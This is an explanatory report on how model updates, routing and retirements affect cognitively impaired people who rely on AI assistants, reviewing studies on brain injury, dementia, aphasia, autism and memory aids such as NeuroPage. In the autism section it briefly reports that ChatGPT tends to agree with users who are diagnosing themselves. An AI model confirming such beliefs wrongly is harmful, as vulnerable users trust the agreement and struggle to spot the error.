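# What AI developers owe cognitively impaired users who depend on a specific model's behavior

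## What does it mean to depend on one model's behavior?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose products, and their developers revise or replace the models behind them several times a year. Some people with memory loss, brain injury, dementia or similar conditions use these products to remember, plan and manage daily tasks. Maria, a hypothetical user, has had serious memory problems since a brain injury. Each morning she dictates her worries to an assistant, such as a call from the pharmacy, her sister's upcoming visit and a letter from the bank. The assistant tells her to find the letter, and gives her the next step only once she has it. If she asks the same question three times in ten minutes, it answers as plainly the third time as the first and doesn't mention that she has asked before.

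Maria is invented, but real users describe similar help. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment, 31 interviewed directly and 14 through caregivers. One 72-year-old man had lost his medicine. His app asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he worked out where the medicine was one prompt at a time.

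Cognitive impairment here means a lasting difficulty with memory, attention, planning, language or social understanding, whatever its cause. The term covers Maria's injury, dementia, aphasia (loss of language after brain damage), autism, ADHD and intellectual disability. For neurological diseases, *A Study Protocol for Persons With Neurological Diseases* also lists slow processing and trouble with executive function, the abilities people use to plan a task, start it and keep it on course.

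A cognitive prosthesis is a tool that regularly performs part of a mental task its user cannot reliably do alone. The term predates chatbots. *Connectivity for Healthcare and Well-Being Management* applies it to Cogknow, a project in which a television and a mobile phone prompted people with dementia to prepare a meal or secure the front door. Such tools generally compensate for a lost function without restoring it, a point that *Informing evaluation of a smartphone application for people with acquired brain injury* includes in its definition. The user therefore usually still has the difficulty if the tool is no longer available.

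In *Domain-Specific Cognitive Prosthesis for Face Memory and Recognition*, a patient with poor face memory recognized 74% of acquaintances' faces unaided and 94% with the prosthesis, in about half the time. Six healthy volunteers became slower with it, and their accuracy tended to fall. After four weeks of use, the patient scored 100% without it, so such tools may sometimes aid recovery as well as compensate for an impairment. A single patient is weak evidence, but the results illustrate how the average user of an AI assistant can reach the opposite judgment from someone who needs it.

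Assistive technology is the wider category: any product that maintains or improves the functioning of a disabled person, whether or not it was made for that purpose. This follows the U.S. Code, which covers any device that "is used to increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities" of people with disabilities, even one bought in an ordinary shop. The World Health Organization's *Assistive technology* uses a stricter definition, in which the product's "primary purpose" must be to maintain or improve functioning. That would include a reminder app but probably exclude ChatGPT. The U.S. definition depends on how Maria uses ChatGPT, so it wouldn't matter that OpenAI could truthfully say it never sold her a memory aid. However, that definition belongs to a law on state assistive technology programs and does not by itself place any duty on a developer.

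### The layers of an assistant

Maria's assistant is a product with several layers, most of which its developer can change separately, though she thinks of it as one thing. The central layer is the model, a network whose responses depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. A snapshot is a dated version of a model with fixed weights. The other layers determine what reaches the model, which model receives it, and what the user gets back.

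| Layer | What it does | What Maria might notice after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Determine how the model responds to a given text | Five steps arrive where one used to |
| System instructions | Text from the developer that the model receives before the user's words | Repeated answers now begin "As I mentioned" |
| Memory | Supplies stored facts and past chats | She has to explain again that her sister handles the bank |
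| Router | Picks the model that answers | The manner shifts halfway through the morning |
| Safety filters | Block, redirect or pause a conversation | A worry about her pills brings up a warning |
| Voice | Takes in speech and speaks the reply | It talks while she is still searching for a word |
| Interface | Buttons, menus and layout | The microphone button is somewhere else |

OpenAI changed several of these layers during 2026. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it introduced "Fast answers" in April, which gives quick replies to common factual questions without using past chats or memory. In June, ChatGPT began to update its memories automatically, keeping the details it rated most important. In October, it began to choose the format of its answers, such as text, a diagram or an interactive tool. Users can switch off Fast answers or return to the older memory system if they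 know which setting to look for.

Changes to a voice assistant can be hard to trace. GPT-Live, OpenAI's 2026 voice model, talks with the user while a separate text model works in the background, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*. In September, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) that the background work could go to either of two newer models. Maria could hear the same voice but get a different kind of answer.

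A cognitively impaired user who depends on a specific model relies mostly on its persona, meaning the stable tone, length and pacing of its responses and the consistent way it handles confusion or distress. Weights, instructions, memory and voice all contribute to the persona. The user can tell that it has changed, but not necessarily why.

### Five kinds of change

The least visible change is re-tuning, where the developer trains a model further or gives it new instructions but keeps its name. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI kept the name GPT-5.5 Instant when it updated the model, then ChatGPT's default, to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". The update probably helped users who found long replies exhausting, but a user who worked down the bullets as a checklist may have suddenly lost her method.

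A moving alias has a similar effect on people who use another company's app. Companies build apps on OpenAI's models through an API, which lets their software send text to a model they request by name. Some names denote a snapshot, while others are aliases for whichever version OpenAI currently assigns. For instance, OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that gpt-4-turbo-preview pointed to a snapshot called gpt-4-0125-preview. If Maria's assistant were a small firm's app for brain injury survivors, and the firm had used an alias, her mornings could change without the firm changing its code. The firm may also be unable to return to the earlier version. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias for the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT, disappeared in February 2026 and that OpenAI had published no dated snapshot matching that version.

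Routing switches a conversation to a model other than the one the user chose. Wu quotes OpenAI's September 2025 announcement that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". A conversation in which a person dictates her worries is likely to be among them. Usage limits can also trigger a switch. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a fallback model for people who had used up their allowance of the main one, but did not list it in the model menu. Maria might get that model only on her worst mornings, when she has asked the most questions, and she could not select it beforehand to see how it behaves.

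A model is deprecated when its developer announces that access will end, and retired when access ends. GPT-5.6 became public on July 9, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) reports that it leaves ChatGPT on December 23, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the new default. Those 167 days are hardly long enough for a person with memory loss to build a routine around the model and benefit from it. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that some users already call the replacement inferior, though complaints in the first days of a rollout are weak evidence about quality.

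Anthropic says that API requests for a retired model "will fail", so the developer of an app that still uses one finds out at once. ChatGPT users get no such error. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that when the company withdrew GPT-4o, an older model whose loss drew public protest, it moved existing conversations to newer models by default. Maria would open yesterday's conversation, see her earlier messages, and get her next answer from a different model.

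Finally, a developer can keep the model but remove a feature built around it. *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI will withdraw both voice modes on December 11, 2026. Users will move to GPT-Live automatically, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Retire ChatGPT Advanced And Standard Voice Modes From December 11* (2026). Advanced voice waits for the user to stop speaking. GPT-Live acknowledges the user mid-speech and slows down on request, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. These acknowledgments might reassure Maria or make her lose track of her sentence, and she has to remember that she can ask the voice to slow down.

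OpenAI's reason is that nearly everyone who uses voice has already switched. But it also says that over 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, by voice or dictation, and even one percent of them would be 1.5 million people. Anyone who depends on both an old voice mode and GPT-5.6 will lose both within twelve days.

### What exactly the user depends on

Maria depends on AI in general if she could move to any competent assistant and be fine within a few days. She depends on a product if she can manage with any model inside ChatGPT but not elsewhere, because she relies on her account, her stored memories, and the position of the button. She depends on a specific model's behavior if she can no longer manage her mornings when the model changes and everything else stays the same.

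Different kinds of dependence need different remedies. A competitor's product can help a user who depends on AI assistants in general, and a way to transfer her data can help if she depends on a particular product. Neither remedy restores an assistant that stops after one step, if that behavior is what she depends on. Losing it would cause a regression, meaning that a task that worked for her before an update fails after it. She needs continuity, which means being able to keep doing what the tool enabled, through the same model or an adequate replacement. Dependence on a model's behavior therefore doesn't automatically give her a claim to the same weights forever.

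Functional reliance is also different from emotional attachment. Functional reliance means that a person does something with the tool that she could not reliably do without it. Emotional attachment means that she cares about the model, or feels that it cares about her. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) looked for both in 1,482 posts from the protest over GPT-4o. About 13% expressed instrumental dependency, mostly on the model as part of someone's work, and 27% expressed attachment. Both appeared in 6.3% of posts, which is nearly half of those that expressed dependency. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, and Lai did not select for disability, so the percentages can't be applied to people like Maria. They do show that each can occur without the other and that the two often occur together.

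A user's complaint may involve only functional dependence. In a forum post titled *Concern*, a heavy user of ChatGPT objected to an earlier plan to withdraw Standard voice, saying that speaking "suits the way my brain works" and that the newer voice broke tasks he or she had set up. The user mentions no diagnosis or grief. Maria might well be fond of her assistant, but she would still need it for practical tasks. A developer that classifies her complaint as attachment will miss that she has stopped opening her mail.

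### Why the usual remedies fail

This report asks what a developer owes a person with a cognitive impairment when it changes or withdraws a model whose behavior she relies on. One possible approach is change control, familiar to medical device makers, which requires a company to specify, test, approve and record a change before it reaches users. A simpler answer is that the developer owes her nothing special, because software changes all the time and a user who dislikes the new version can read the notice, compare the alternatives and rewrite her prompt.

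For Maria, each of these is a memory and planning task. The notice is one example. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who use a deprecated model through the API, often months ahead, but if Maria uses someone else's app, the email goes to the app's maker. In ChatGPT, she may find the news in the release notes, among entries on payment methods and sticker packs. She then has to understand it and still remember it when the change happens. Meng and colleagues interviewed a 68-year-old woman with mild impairment whose app had shown her a warning. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. Another participant's son had configured her settings. The study mostly covered health apps, and none of its participants were facing a model's retirement, so applying it to Maria is an inference, though a small one.

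Anthropic advises customers to test their applications on newer models well before a model's retirement date. A person doing this on her own has to run the same task twice, remember both results and judge which one she could accept. *Smart Assistive Technology for Cooking for People With Cognitive Impairments* lists planning, working memory, multitasking and problem solving among the abilities that a traumatic brain injury can affect, and a fair comparison requires most of them.

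Rewriting the prompt may be the hardest of all, because Maria never wrote one. The model gave her single steps without being asked. To get them back, she would have to notice that the replies have grown longer, realize that this is what is troubling her, and put it into words. She seems at least as likely to conclude that her memory is getting worse.

None of this is easy for people without impairments either. In *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, the technology writer Jason Snell (2026) wrote that an email announcing the end of some audio models he used caused "a great deal of work for me". He could do the work himself. A relative could do it for Maria, if she has one who is willing and who knows how her mornings go, but she would then hand over some control of a tool that had let her manage alone.

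A better reply for developers is that the assistant itself could maintain the routine when the model changes. OpenAI describes its 2026 memory updates as a way for ChatGPT to understand users' preferences so they don't have to repeat themselves. If a new model reliably picked up from past chats that Maria wants one step at a time and no comment when she repeats a question, much of the problem would disappear. The developer would have to test whether it does, since Maria is poorly placed to report a failure.

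## How do people with cognitive impairments use AI assistants?

People with cognitive impairments use AI assistants mostly to remember things, break tasks into steps and find the right words. Researchers have recorded these uses among people with brain injury, dementia, aphasia, autism, ADHD and intellectual disability. Most of the studies are small or brief, and the two with the best evidence of a lasting benefit each followed one person.

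### Brain injury

The study closest to Maria's situation, *Investigating the Day-to-Day Experiences of Users with Traumatic Brain Injury* (Hu, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2023), predates most of today's chatbots. The researchers gave nine adults with moderate to severe injuries speakers running Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for four weeks, interviewed them weekly, and analyzed 8,313 entries from the speakers' logs.

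Participants used Alexa for medication reminders, cooking timers, shopping lists and word definitions, among other things. One 37-year-old with memory problems told it when they had started a task, then later asked it for the start time. This was useful because Alexa could store a fact and repeat it on request, without a screen. It did worse at closely related tasks. It couldn't delete old notes by voice command, so asking for the start time could bring back three different times. When the same person tried to record that they had just taken a sleeping pill, Alexa kept asking when to remind them.

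Participants tended to blame themselves for such failures. The 37-year-old ended the pill episode angrily, saying "mostly it's my fault", and another participant wondered, "Did I mess it up 'cause I had a brain injury". Maria might well blame her memory too. Updates were already a problem in 2023. The 37-year-old found that a description in Alexa's phone app was out of date after what they guessed were 50 updates.

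Only one of the nine participants said they would stop using Alexa after the study. But the speaker played a daily reminder to talk to Alexa, so four weeks of use is weak evidence that anyone had come to rely on it.

### Mild cognitive impairment and dementia

Dementia researchers have often asked people what they might do with an assistant. In *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Dementia Resilience Building Activities*, Kot, Engineer and colleagues (2026) introduced ChatGPT and other AI tools to 39 members of online dementia support groups in the United States, all of whom had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline in memory or thinking. In workshops and interviews between September 2023 and March 2024, the participants imagined using the tools to write memoirs, prepare questions for a doctor, or tell relatives about a diagnosis.

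Workshop participants with dementia especially valued plain wording, such as a simple version of a dense medical abstract. However, some answers described dementia as a tragedy, which clashed with their efforts to stay hopeful. They also worried that a tool that didn't account for their good and bad days could push them to do too much. In *Shared Stories, Shared Bonds* (Arets, Houben and colleagues, 2026), people with dementia similarly tried text, image and music generators together. Workshops like these can show what people want from AI, but not whether they would depend on it.

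The people Meng and colleagues interviewed, who had used AI in daily life, disagreed about step-by-step prompting. It helped one man find his medicine, but it wore out another, aged 60, who wanted to chat and get information like anyone else. He said that even when he was tired, "it still wants me to go step by step", and that he then no longer wanted to use it. Step-by-step prompting seems to help most when the user can skip the steps.

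People with more severe impairments complained less often. One caregiver said of a woman in her care, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues warn against taking such silence for satisfaction, since people may have lost the ability to object, lowered their expectations, or left the difficult parts to a caregiver. A developer that judges an update by complaints will therefore hear little from some of the people the update affects most.

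Users may also be unable to spot an assistant's mistakes. Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi, in *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, ran focus groups that included an 82-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment. He described quizzing a chatbot about history he had taken part in. The chatbot gave a different account, then apologized for getting the facts wrong. If he hadn't been there, he said, "I would have believed everything the machine told me." He caught the error because he still remembered the events. Maria might not notice if her assistant gave the wrong day for her sister's visit.

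### Aphasia

*Harnessing AI for aphasia* (Allen, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a 75-year-old former software engineer who wanted to write his autobiography eight years after a stroke. He attended ten sessions over 14 weeks. In each, he wrote for 25 minutes without ChatGPT, then spent 25 minutes using it to edit or expand his sentences. A clinician helped him throughout, and he had a flow chart of suggested prompts.

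With ChatGPT, his text had almost no errors. In the last five sessions he produced 32 sentences with it, and the researchers marked one as awkward. Without it he produced nine sentences, with about two errors in each. The sessions gave him enough text for a printed book, which he gave to friends and family. A year later, he reported still using ChatGPT.

One man with aphasia got the most from ChatGPT when it stayed close to his own words. He preferred the prompt "edit the following", and in three sessions he criticized ChatGPT for sometimes writing long, complicated sentences, which are also harder for a person with aphasia to check. The researchers counted mistakes in grammar, wording and punctuation, but a text can have none of these and still not say what its author meant. His background in software probably helped him learn the tool faster than most people would, but he still needed a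 clinician to show him how to prompt it.

### Autism and ADHD

Many autistic users treat ChatGPT as a translator. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr by people who identified as autistic. Some pasted in blunt drafts and got back polite emails, or asked what an ambiguous message meant. Others were unable to start on anything, so they listed everything they had to do and asked ChatGPT to put it in order.

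These users valued the assistant's patience and lack of judgment. They could return to the same worry without wearing out the people they loved, and one liked that it "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Some found its literal, logical style familiar. *NeuroBridge* (2025) reports that autistic workers in an earlier study preferred a language model to colleagues for help with communication, partly because it was neutral and easy to reach.

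ChatGPT's accepting manner could also mislead users. In their posts, they warned one another that it tends to agree with people who are trying to diagnose themselves. When it wrongly agrees, the error is hard to notice because it confirms what the user already suspects. The posts are limited evidence because the researchers couldn't verify anyone's diagnosis, and people who struggle to write are unlikely to have posted.

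For people with ADHD, an assistant may help most by naming the next small task. Participants in *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026) assessed a tool that divides up programming work. One described its effect as "here are the little things, and this is the next one". Another thought its structured guidance and clear workflow would make it easier to stay focused, which suggests that a predictable format itself helps. A man who used the tool said it helped him start and finish tasks. More knowledgeable participants were cautious about whether it would help people finish tasks or stay focused.

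*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites studies of "power users" with conditions such as autism or ADHD who build elaborate prompting routines. They have probably fitted these routines to the behavior of particular models. A change of model could create more work for them than for other users, although they may also be the best at repairing their routines.

### Intellectual disability

The longest study followed a woman with Down syndrome who used Alexa at home for nine months. Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, counted roughly 600 to 850 interactions in a typical month, with music the most common request. The woman had earlier given up on a tablet because its menus and icons frustrated her.

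Alexa also addressed her by name and reminded her to do things such as take her medicine or wear her glasses outside. She acted on 1,280 of 1,350 such prompts, including all 270 about medicine. Before that, when a caregiver usually reminded her, she took her medicine about half the time. The earlier figure is only an estimate, but a change of that size is hard to dismiss. Senette suggests that combining reminders at fixed times with others that varied from day to day helped her keep noticing them.

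She had trouble with Alexa commands that required a particular word. She rarely managed to use notifications, for example, because she had to say "notification", which wasn't part of her everyday vocabulary. Alexa also lost track of conversations. If she asked what was on television and then why a certain program wasn't listed, it often replied that it didn't understand. Assistants built on language models handle follow-up questions better, so this problem matters less now.

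One user called her device "my Alexa" and worried that relatives who used it might change how it behaved, though Amazon could change it far more than they could.

### Trial use or lasting reliance?

Senette's participant was also without her assistant throughout August 2025, when the device was off, and in September she used it more than in any other month. She may have missed it, or it may have felt new again. Alexa could remind her only while it was on, so the count of 270 doesn't show whether she took her medicine in August. A company would need to know that before withdrawing such a product.

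Her case and the aphasia case show that an assistant can bring measurable benefits for months. They are weaker evidence that the benefits depend on one model's behavior. Scheduled reminders are one of an assistant's simplest features, and another product might have provided them equally well. Neither study tested whether a different tone, pace or length of reply would have changed the result. Evidence that these qualities matter comes mainly from users' accounts. Those accounts are fairly consistent across conditions, which makes them credible, but they can't show how much a user would lose if the behavior changed.

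Some optimistic claims about AI for people with cognitive impairments are supported by even less evidence. *Transforming Perceptions* (2025) describes generative AI as a "cognitive copilot" that could help with budgeting, navigating a city and reading body language. Its argument is based on a review of existing literature, without new data from users.

### How many people are affected?

No one appears to have published a count of cognitively impaired people who use general-purpose assistants. The nearest figure comes from the UK survey by Rogers and colleagues, in which 13 of 92 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment (14%) used generative AI, the same share as among healthy older adults. Most users in the survey used it less than once a month, whereas Maria uses it daily.

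Even if the 92 respondents were a representative sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 23%. They probably weren't representative, since the survey was online. It also covered only older people with mild conditions, so it can't be used to estimate the share among people with brain injury, autism or ADHD.

Larger surveys mostly measure something else:

- Pew Research Center (2026) provides a baseline for the general population. In its February survey of 5,119 U.S. adults, about four in ten used chatbots to search for information.
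- ADM+S Centre's *Digital divide narrows but gaps remain for Australians as GenAI use surges* (2025) reports that about a third of Australians with disability have used generative AI, against 46% of Australians overall. But the index behind these figures counts any chronic disability, health condition or injury that restricts everyday activities, according to AIHW's *Australian Digital Inclusion Index (ADII)*. A person with a bad back could count alongside a person with dementia.
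- The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) covers 1,070 disabled people in the United States, all of whom already used AI. It therefore can't show what share of disabled people do.

The lack of a count of cognitively impaired users who depend on a specific model matters for policy because some protections are expensive. Keeping an old model available for an extra year might be reasonable if a million people need it to manage their day, but hard to justify if 200 do. Without a count, developers can assume the group is tiny while advocates assume it is huge, and regulators have no baseline for judging whether retiring a model caused harm. Cheaper measures, such as a notice in plain language, are easier to defend without a count.

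The most useful number would be how many users with cognitive impairments could no longer do an important task if the model changed. Developers could estimate it with a voluntary survey, though some people would be reluctant to answer. Participants in Kot and colleagues' workshops worried that if others knew they used AI, they might seem more capable than they were and lose support from caregivers.

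### Does offloading weaken the skills that remain?

One objection to encouraging these uses is that handing mental work to a tool, known as cognitive offloading, may cause people to lose abilities they stop using. For someone with an impairment, the remaining skills may be especially valuable and hard to regain once lost.

One autistic user described by Ma and colleagues relied on ChatGPT for more and more messages, until they "couldn't even send an email without running through ChatGPT". One participant in Hu and colleagues' study didn't want to rely on Alexa and had hoped it "would make me better at stuff". Another feared that after telling Alexa something meant for a therapist, they would feel free to forget it and never bring it up with the therapist. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) mentions a student with dyslexia who questioned how much people still need to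 learn spelling when AI can correct it.

The aphasia study has the only relevant measurements. Without ChatGPT, the man wrote 36 sentences in the first five sessions but only nine in the last five. His errors per sentence rose from 1.5 to 2, but his sentences also grew from about 10 words to 13, so his errors per word hardly changed. His unaided writing may have declined, or he may have been attempting harder sentences or saving his effort for the half of the session when he had help. With one patient and no comparison group, Allen and colleagues couldn't tell which.

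Other evidence points the opposite way. The patient with poor face memory described earlier did better without the prosthesis after using it for four weeks. Senette found that the woman with Down syndrome went from needing to repeat failed commands about 20% of the time to under 10%. This shows that she learned to use Alexa, but not that her speech or memory improved.

Skill loss is plausible but unproven, and the risk probably differs between users. The person who stopped writing emails unaided had a skill that could fade, but Maria's injury had already damaged her memory, and refusing to help her is unlikely to restore it.

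Ma and colleagues propose "beneficial friction", in which an assistant asks users to outline a task before it helps. Some apps in Meng and colleagues' study already did something similar. Before advising a 70-year-old woman, one app asked whether and when she had eaten, and she could recall some of it if she went slowly. But a 66-year-old woman said of her apps' extra steps and restrictions, "these accessibility designs themselves are big barriers." Such friction is easier to justify when the user has chosen it.

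If offloading does weaken skills, developers should be more careful about withdrawing a model, because users may cope less well without it than they did before they started using it. The autistic user who could no longer send an email alone would face this problem if ChatGPT stopped writing emails well.

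## Why can a better model leave such a user worse off?

A model can be better for most people and still leave a cognitively impaired user less able to get through her day. She built her routine around the old model slowly, perhaps without being able to describe it. An update can remove the cues that kept the routine going. The impairment that made her need the assistant then makes it hard for her to work out what went wrong and learn a new routine.

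Suppose the developer replaces Maria's model with a more capable one. When she mentions the letter from the bank, the new model tells her to find the letter, check the account number, call the bank and write down the name of whoever answers. Most people would probably prefer this answer, since it saves them from asking four times. Maria goes to look for the letter, and by the time she finds it she has forgotten the other three steps.

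### Habits that people cannot describe

Psychologists distinguish declarative memory, which holds facts and events that a person can state, from procedural memory, which holds skills and habits that show only in what the person does. Brain damage can ruin declarative memory while sparing much of procedural memory.

*Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes an attempt to teach eight rare words, such as "quotidian", to H.M., a man with profound amnesia. Healthy people needed 7.3 trials on average to learn the meanings. H.M. had learned none of them after 20 trials, when the researchers stopped and estimated that he would have needed 335.

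People with damage this severe can still form habits. Two patients with large lesions in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus, had no capacity for declarative memory. Over many weeks they learned to pick the correct object from each of eight pairs. They chose correctly more and more often, even though they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects at the start of each session. When the researchers changed the format of the task, the patients' performance collapsed.

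This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to a model update. The patients could use what they had learned, but it was too rigid to work after a change that a healthy person might have handled easily. Most cognitively impaired people who use AI assistants have milder impairments than these two patients and can use some declarative memory to adapt, so they will probably lose part of a routine more often than all of it.

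People whose condition does not begin with memory loss can also have trouble applying what they learn to new situations. *So Many Are "Few," but so Few Are Also "Few"* concerns the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia, which first affects conduct and judgment. Patients in the earlier phases seemed able to learn simple tasks with well-defined rules, but might not apply what they had learned to related situations. The researchers suggest that caregivers tell the patient what to do in each situation. The sample was small and mostly male, so the study is only weak evidence about other people with dementia.

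Maria's habit might be to tell the assistant what worries her, do the one thing it tells her to do, and come back. If she learned this habit the way the two patients learned theirs, she could follow it every morning and still be unable to explain it to her sister or a support agent.

### The cues that start each step

Therapists often build routines by attaching an action to a cue. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* gives the example of a person who decides to take her medication when she brushes her teeth in the morning. Brushing is then more likely to prompt her to take the pills without a separate effort to remember. According to the same review, 41% of stroke survivors have trouble with prospective memory, or remembering to do something later.

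Much of the evidence on what happens when cues move comes from communication devices for people who cannot speak. The user touches symbols on a grid, sometimes several in sequence, and the device speaks the word. Searching the grid by eye takes time and attention, but experienced users stop searching. In *Manual motor-plan similarity affects lexical recall on a speech-generating device*, Dukhovny and Gahl (2014) quote one who said "you could put a towel over my screen" and they would still find every word.

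Dukhovny and Gahl tested how quickly such knowledge forms. Twenty adults without disabilities, who had never used a communication device, practiced each word on one seven to eleven times. They then saw lists of six words and recalled them, either aloud or on the device. People who remember a list as sounds tend to confuse words that sound alike, so people who remember it as movements should confuse words that require similar movements. The participants did have more trouble with such words when they answered on the device. Within about half an hour, they had begun to store words partly as movements on that particular machine. Dukhovny and Gahl warn that switching devices or moving symbols may therefore make users less fluent and burden their working memory.

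*Consistent Symbol Location Affects Motor Learning in Preschoolers Without Disabilities* (Thistle, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 children whose symbols stayed in the same place across five sessions with 12 whose symbols changed places each session. The two groups were equally fast in the first session, but by the fifth the children with fixed symbols were significantly faster, by an average of about three seconds according to a summary by Wynne (2018) in *AACademics*. All the children with fixed symbols improved, while some of the others barely did.

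Moving the symbols left those children no slower than beginners, but it kept some of them from becoming much better. A developer that changes an assistant every few months could do the same to a user who needs most of that time to learn how it behaves.

A related experiment suggests that designers can expand an interface without discarding what people have learned. Adults without disabilities practiced some words as six large icons that filled the screen, and others as six small icons already in their final places on a 40-position grid, with the rest hidden. When all 40 icons appeared, the adults found the words they had practiced as small icons faster and more accurately.

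None of the participants in these three experiments had a disability, and Thistle and colleagues say it is critical to repeat their work with children who use such devices. People with memory impairments seem likely to lose more from a change than these participants did, because many of them lack the attention and working memory needed to search for symbols that have moved. They might instead lose less, because they had learned less before the change.

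Few of the cues in Maria's conversations have a position on a screen. One may be that the reply is short enough to hear in one go. Another may be that the assistant then stops talking, which prompts her to get up and act. The model's designers may never have intended either as a cue, and they could remove both while trying to make the answers more complete.

### Why relearning may cost more than learning

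A person without an impairment usually learns a changed product by trying things and remembering what failed. Some rehabilitation therapists avoid this method with people who have memory loss. They use errorless learning, in which the teacher prevents mistakes by dividing the task into small steps, demonstrating each one, discouraging guesses and correcting any error immediately. They may add spaced retrieval, in which the learner recalls the same information after longer and longer intervals.

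*Designing Serious Computer Games for People With Moderate and Advanced Dementia* explains why mistakes might do more harm to learners with dementia. A healthy person remembers that an action was a mistake and avoids it next time. A person with dementia may retain the action but forget that it was wrong, and so become more likely to repeat it.

The evidence for this is mixed. The *Study protocol of the multi-site randomised controlled REDALI-DEM trial* cites a meta-analysis that favored errorless learning, with an effect size of 0.87. If scores are normally distributed, the average person taught without errors would do better than about 81% of those taught by trial and error. However, the trials in people with Alzheimer's disease had been small. *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia* reports that people with dementia in the REDALI-DEM trial improved at everyday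 tasks under both methods, with no clear advantage for errorless learning. So people with dementia can relearn a task when someone trains them, and mistakes may matter less than the theory predicts.

How well people retain a skill may depend on how they are taught. When people learned to use a handheld electronic organizer, those who received systematic instruction retained the skill better after 30 days than those who learned by trial and error. Immediately after training, they were also better at using it with people other than their instructor. A developer that checked on users only the day after an update could miss a difference that appears a month later.

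A model update usually comes with no trainer. Maria mentions the bank, hears four steps and acts on the one she remembers best, which is to call the bank. She doesn't have the letter with her and can't answer the first question. If this happens on several mornings, she may learn to call the bank first.

Learning a second time would probably be harder for her than the first. When she started, she had no older habit to interfere with the new one. A therapist or her sister may have sat with her for the first few weeks, but neither would know that she needs help again. If her condition were progressive, like most dementias, her memory would also be worse than it was the first time.

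Learning to use a memory aid the first time can be hard enough. *Memory rehabilitation* describes a 19-year-old with severe memory deficits who needed six months of intensive training to use a paper notebook. The patient learned what each section was for, then how to write in it, and then how to use it in everyday settings. An assistant that accepts speech should be much easier to learn than a notebook with sections. Some of what Maria learned would also carry over when the model changed, since she would still know how to open the app and dictate. No one appears to have compared the effort of learning an AI assistant with the effort of relearning it, so the claim that relearning is harder is an inference.

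The developer may not learn that anything is wrong, because Maria may blame herself for the failures, as participants in Hu and colleagues' study tended to do.

### What happened when researchers took a memory aid away

The best evidence on losing a memory aid comes from trials of NeuroPage, a service that sends reminders to a pager at set times. Staff enter the schedule and maintain the system, so the user only has to read the messages. Wilson, Evans and colleagues first tested it with 15 people who had serious everyday memory problems (*Evaluation of NeuroPage*, 1997).

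A larger trial followed, with 143 people aged 8 to 83, most of whom had had a head injury or a stroke. More than 80% of those who completed it were significantly more successful at everyday activities, such as taking medication and keeping appointments, when they had the pager. Most of these people were still doing significantly better seven weeks after they returned it.

*A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) reports separately on the 63 participants with traumatic brain injury. Participants chose the tasks they needed reminders for. After a two-week baseline, one group had the pager for seven weeks and then gave it back, while the other group waited seven weeks and then received it. The researchers recorded the share of tasks participants completed during the baseline and in the last two weeks of each later stage.

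| Stage | Pager first | Waiting list first |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no pager | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| First seven weeks | 71.8% (with pager) | 49.1% (no pager) |
| Next seven weeks | 67.2% (pager returned) | 73.6% (with pager) |

The waiting group barely changed until it received the pager, so time alone doesn't explain the gains. The first group lost only 4.6 percentage points after giving the pager back, and so kept about four-fifths of its gains. This counts against the simplest worry about AI assistants, that a user loses every benefit as soon as the tool is gone. Seven weeks of reminders seem to have been enough for many participants to establish a routine that continued after the reminders stopped.

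*Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008) reports results for 36 people in the same trial who had had strokes. The pager helped them too, but their performance fell back to its original level after they returned it. They were older than the participants with traumatic injuries, had been injured more recently, and had poorer executive function.

Executive function seems to be part of the explanation. Even among the participants with traumatic injuries, those with poorer executive function kept less of the benefit, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for demographic differences between the groups. This correlation can't show that better planning ability would have preserved the stroke group's routines. But it suggests that the people who find it hardest to plan without a tool also keep the least of its benefit when it goes away. A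 developer that looked only at the average user, or only at users with traumatic injuries, would underestimate the harm.

A routine that lasts seven weeks may also fail later. A pager and a checklist had once helped R.P., a woman with frontal lobe damage who had difficulty acting on her intentions. *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient* (Fish, Manly and Wilson, 2008) reports that ten years later she no longer used either and had considerable everyday problems. Those problems may have had causes besides the loss of the aids.

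NeuroPage also does not help everyone equally. *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis* covers 38 people who received either reminders or irrelevant messages, such as news headlines, on their phones. Their scores on an everyday memory questionnaire were nearly the same either way, although their diaries showed fewer forgotten items with the reminders. The benefit of a memory aid, and so the harm of losing it, can depend on what researchers measure.

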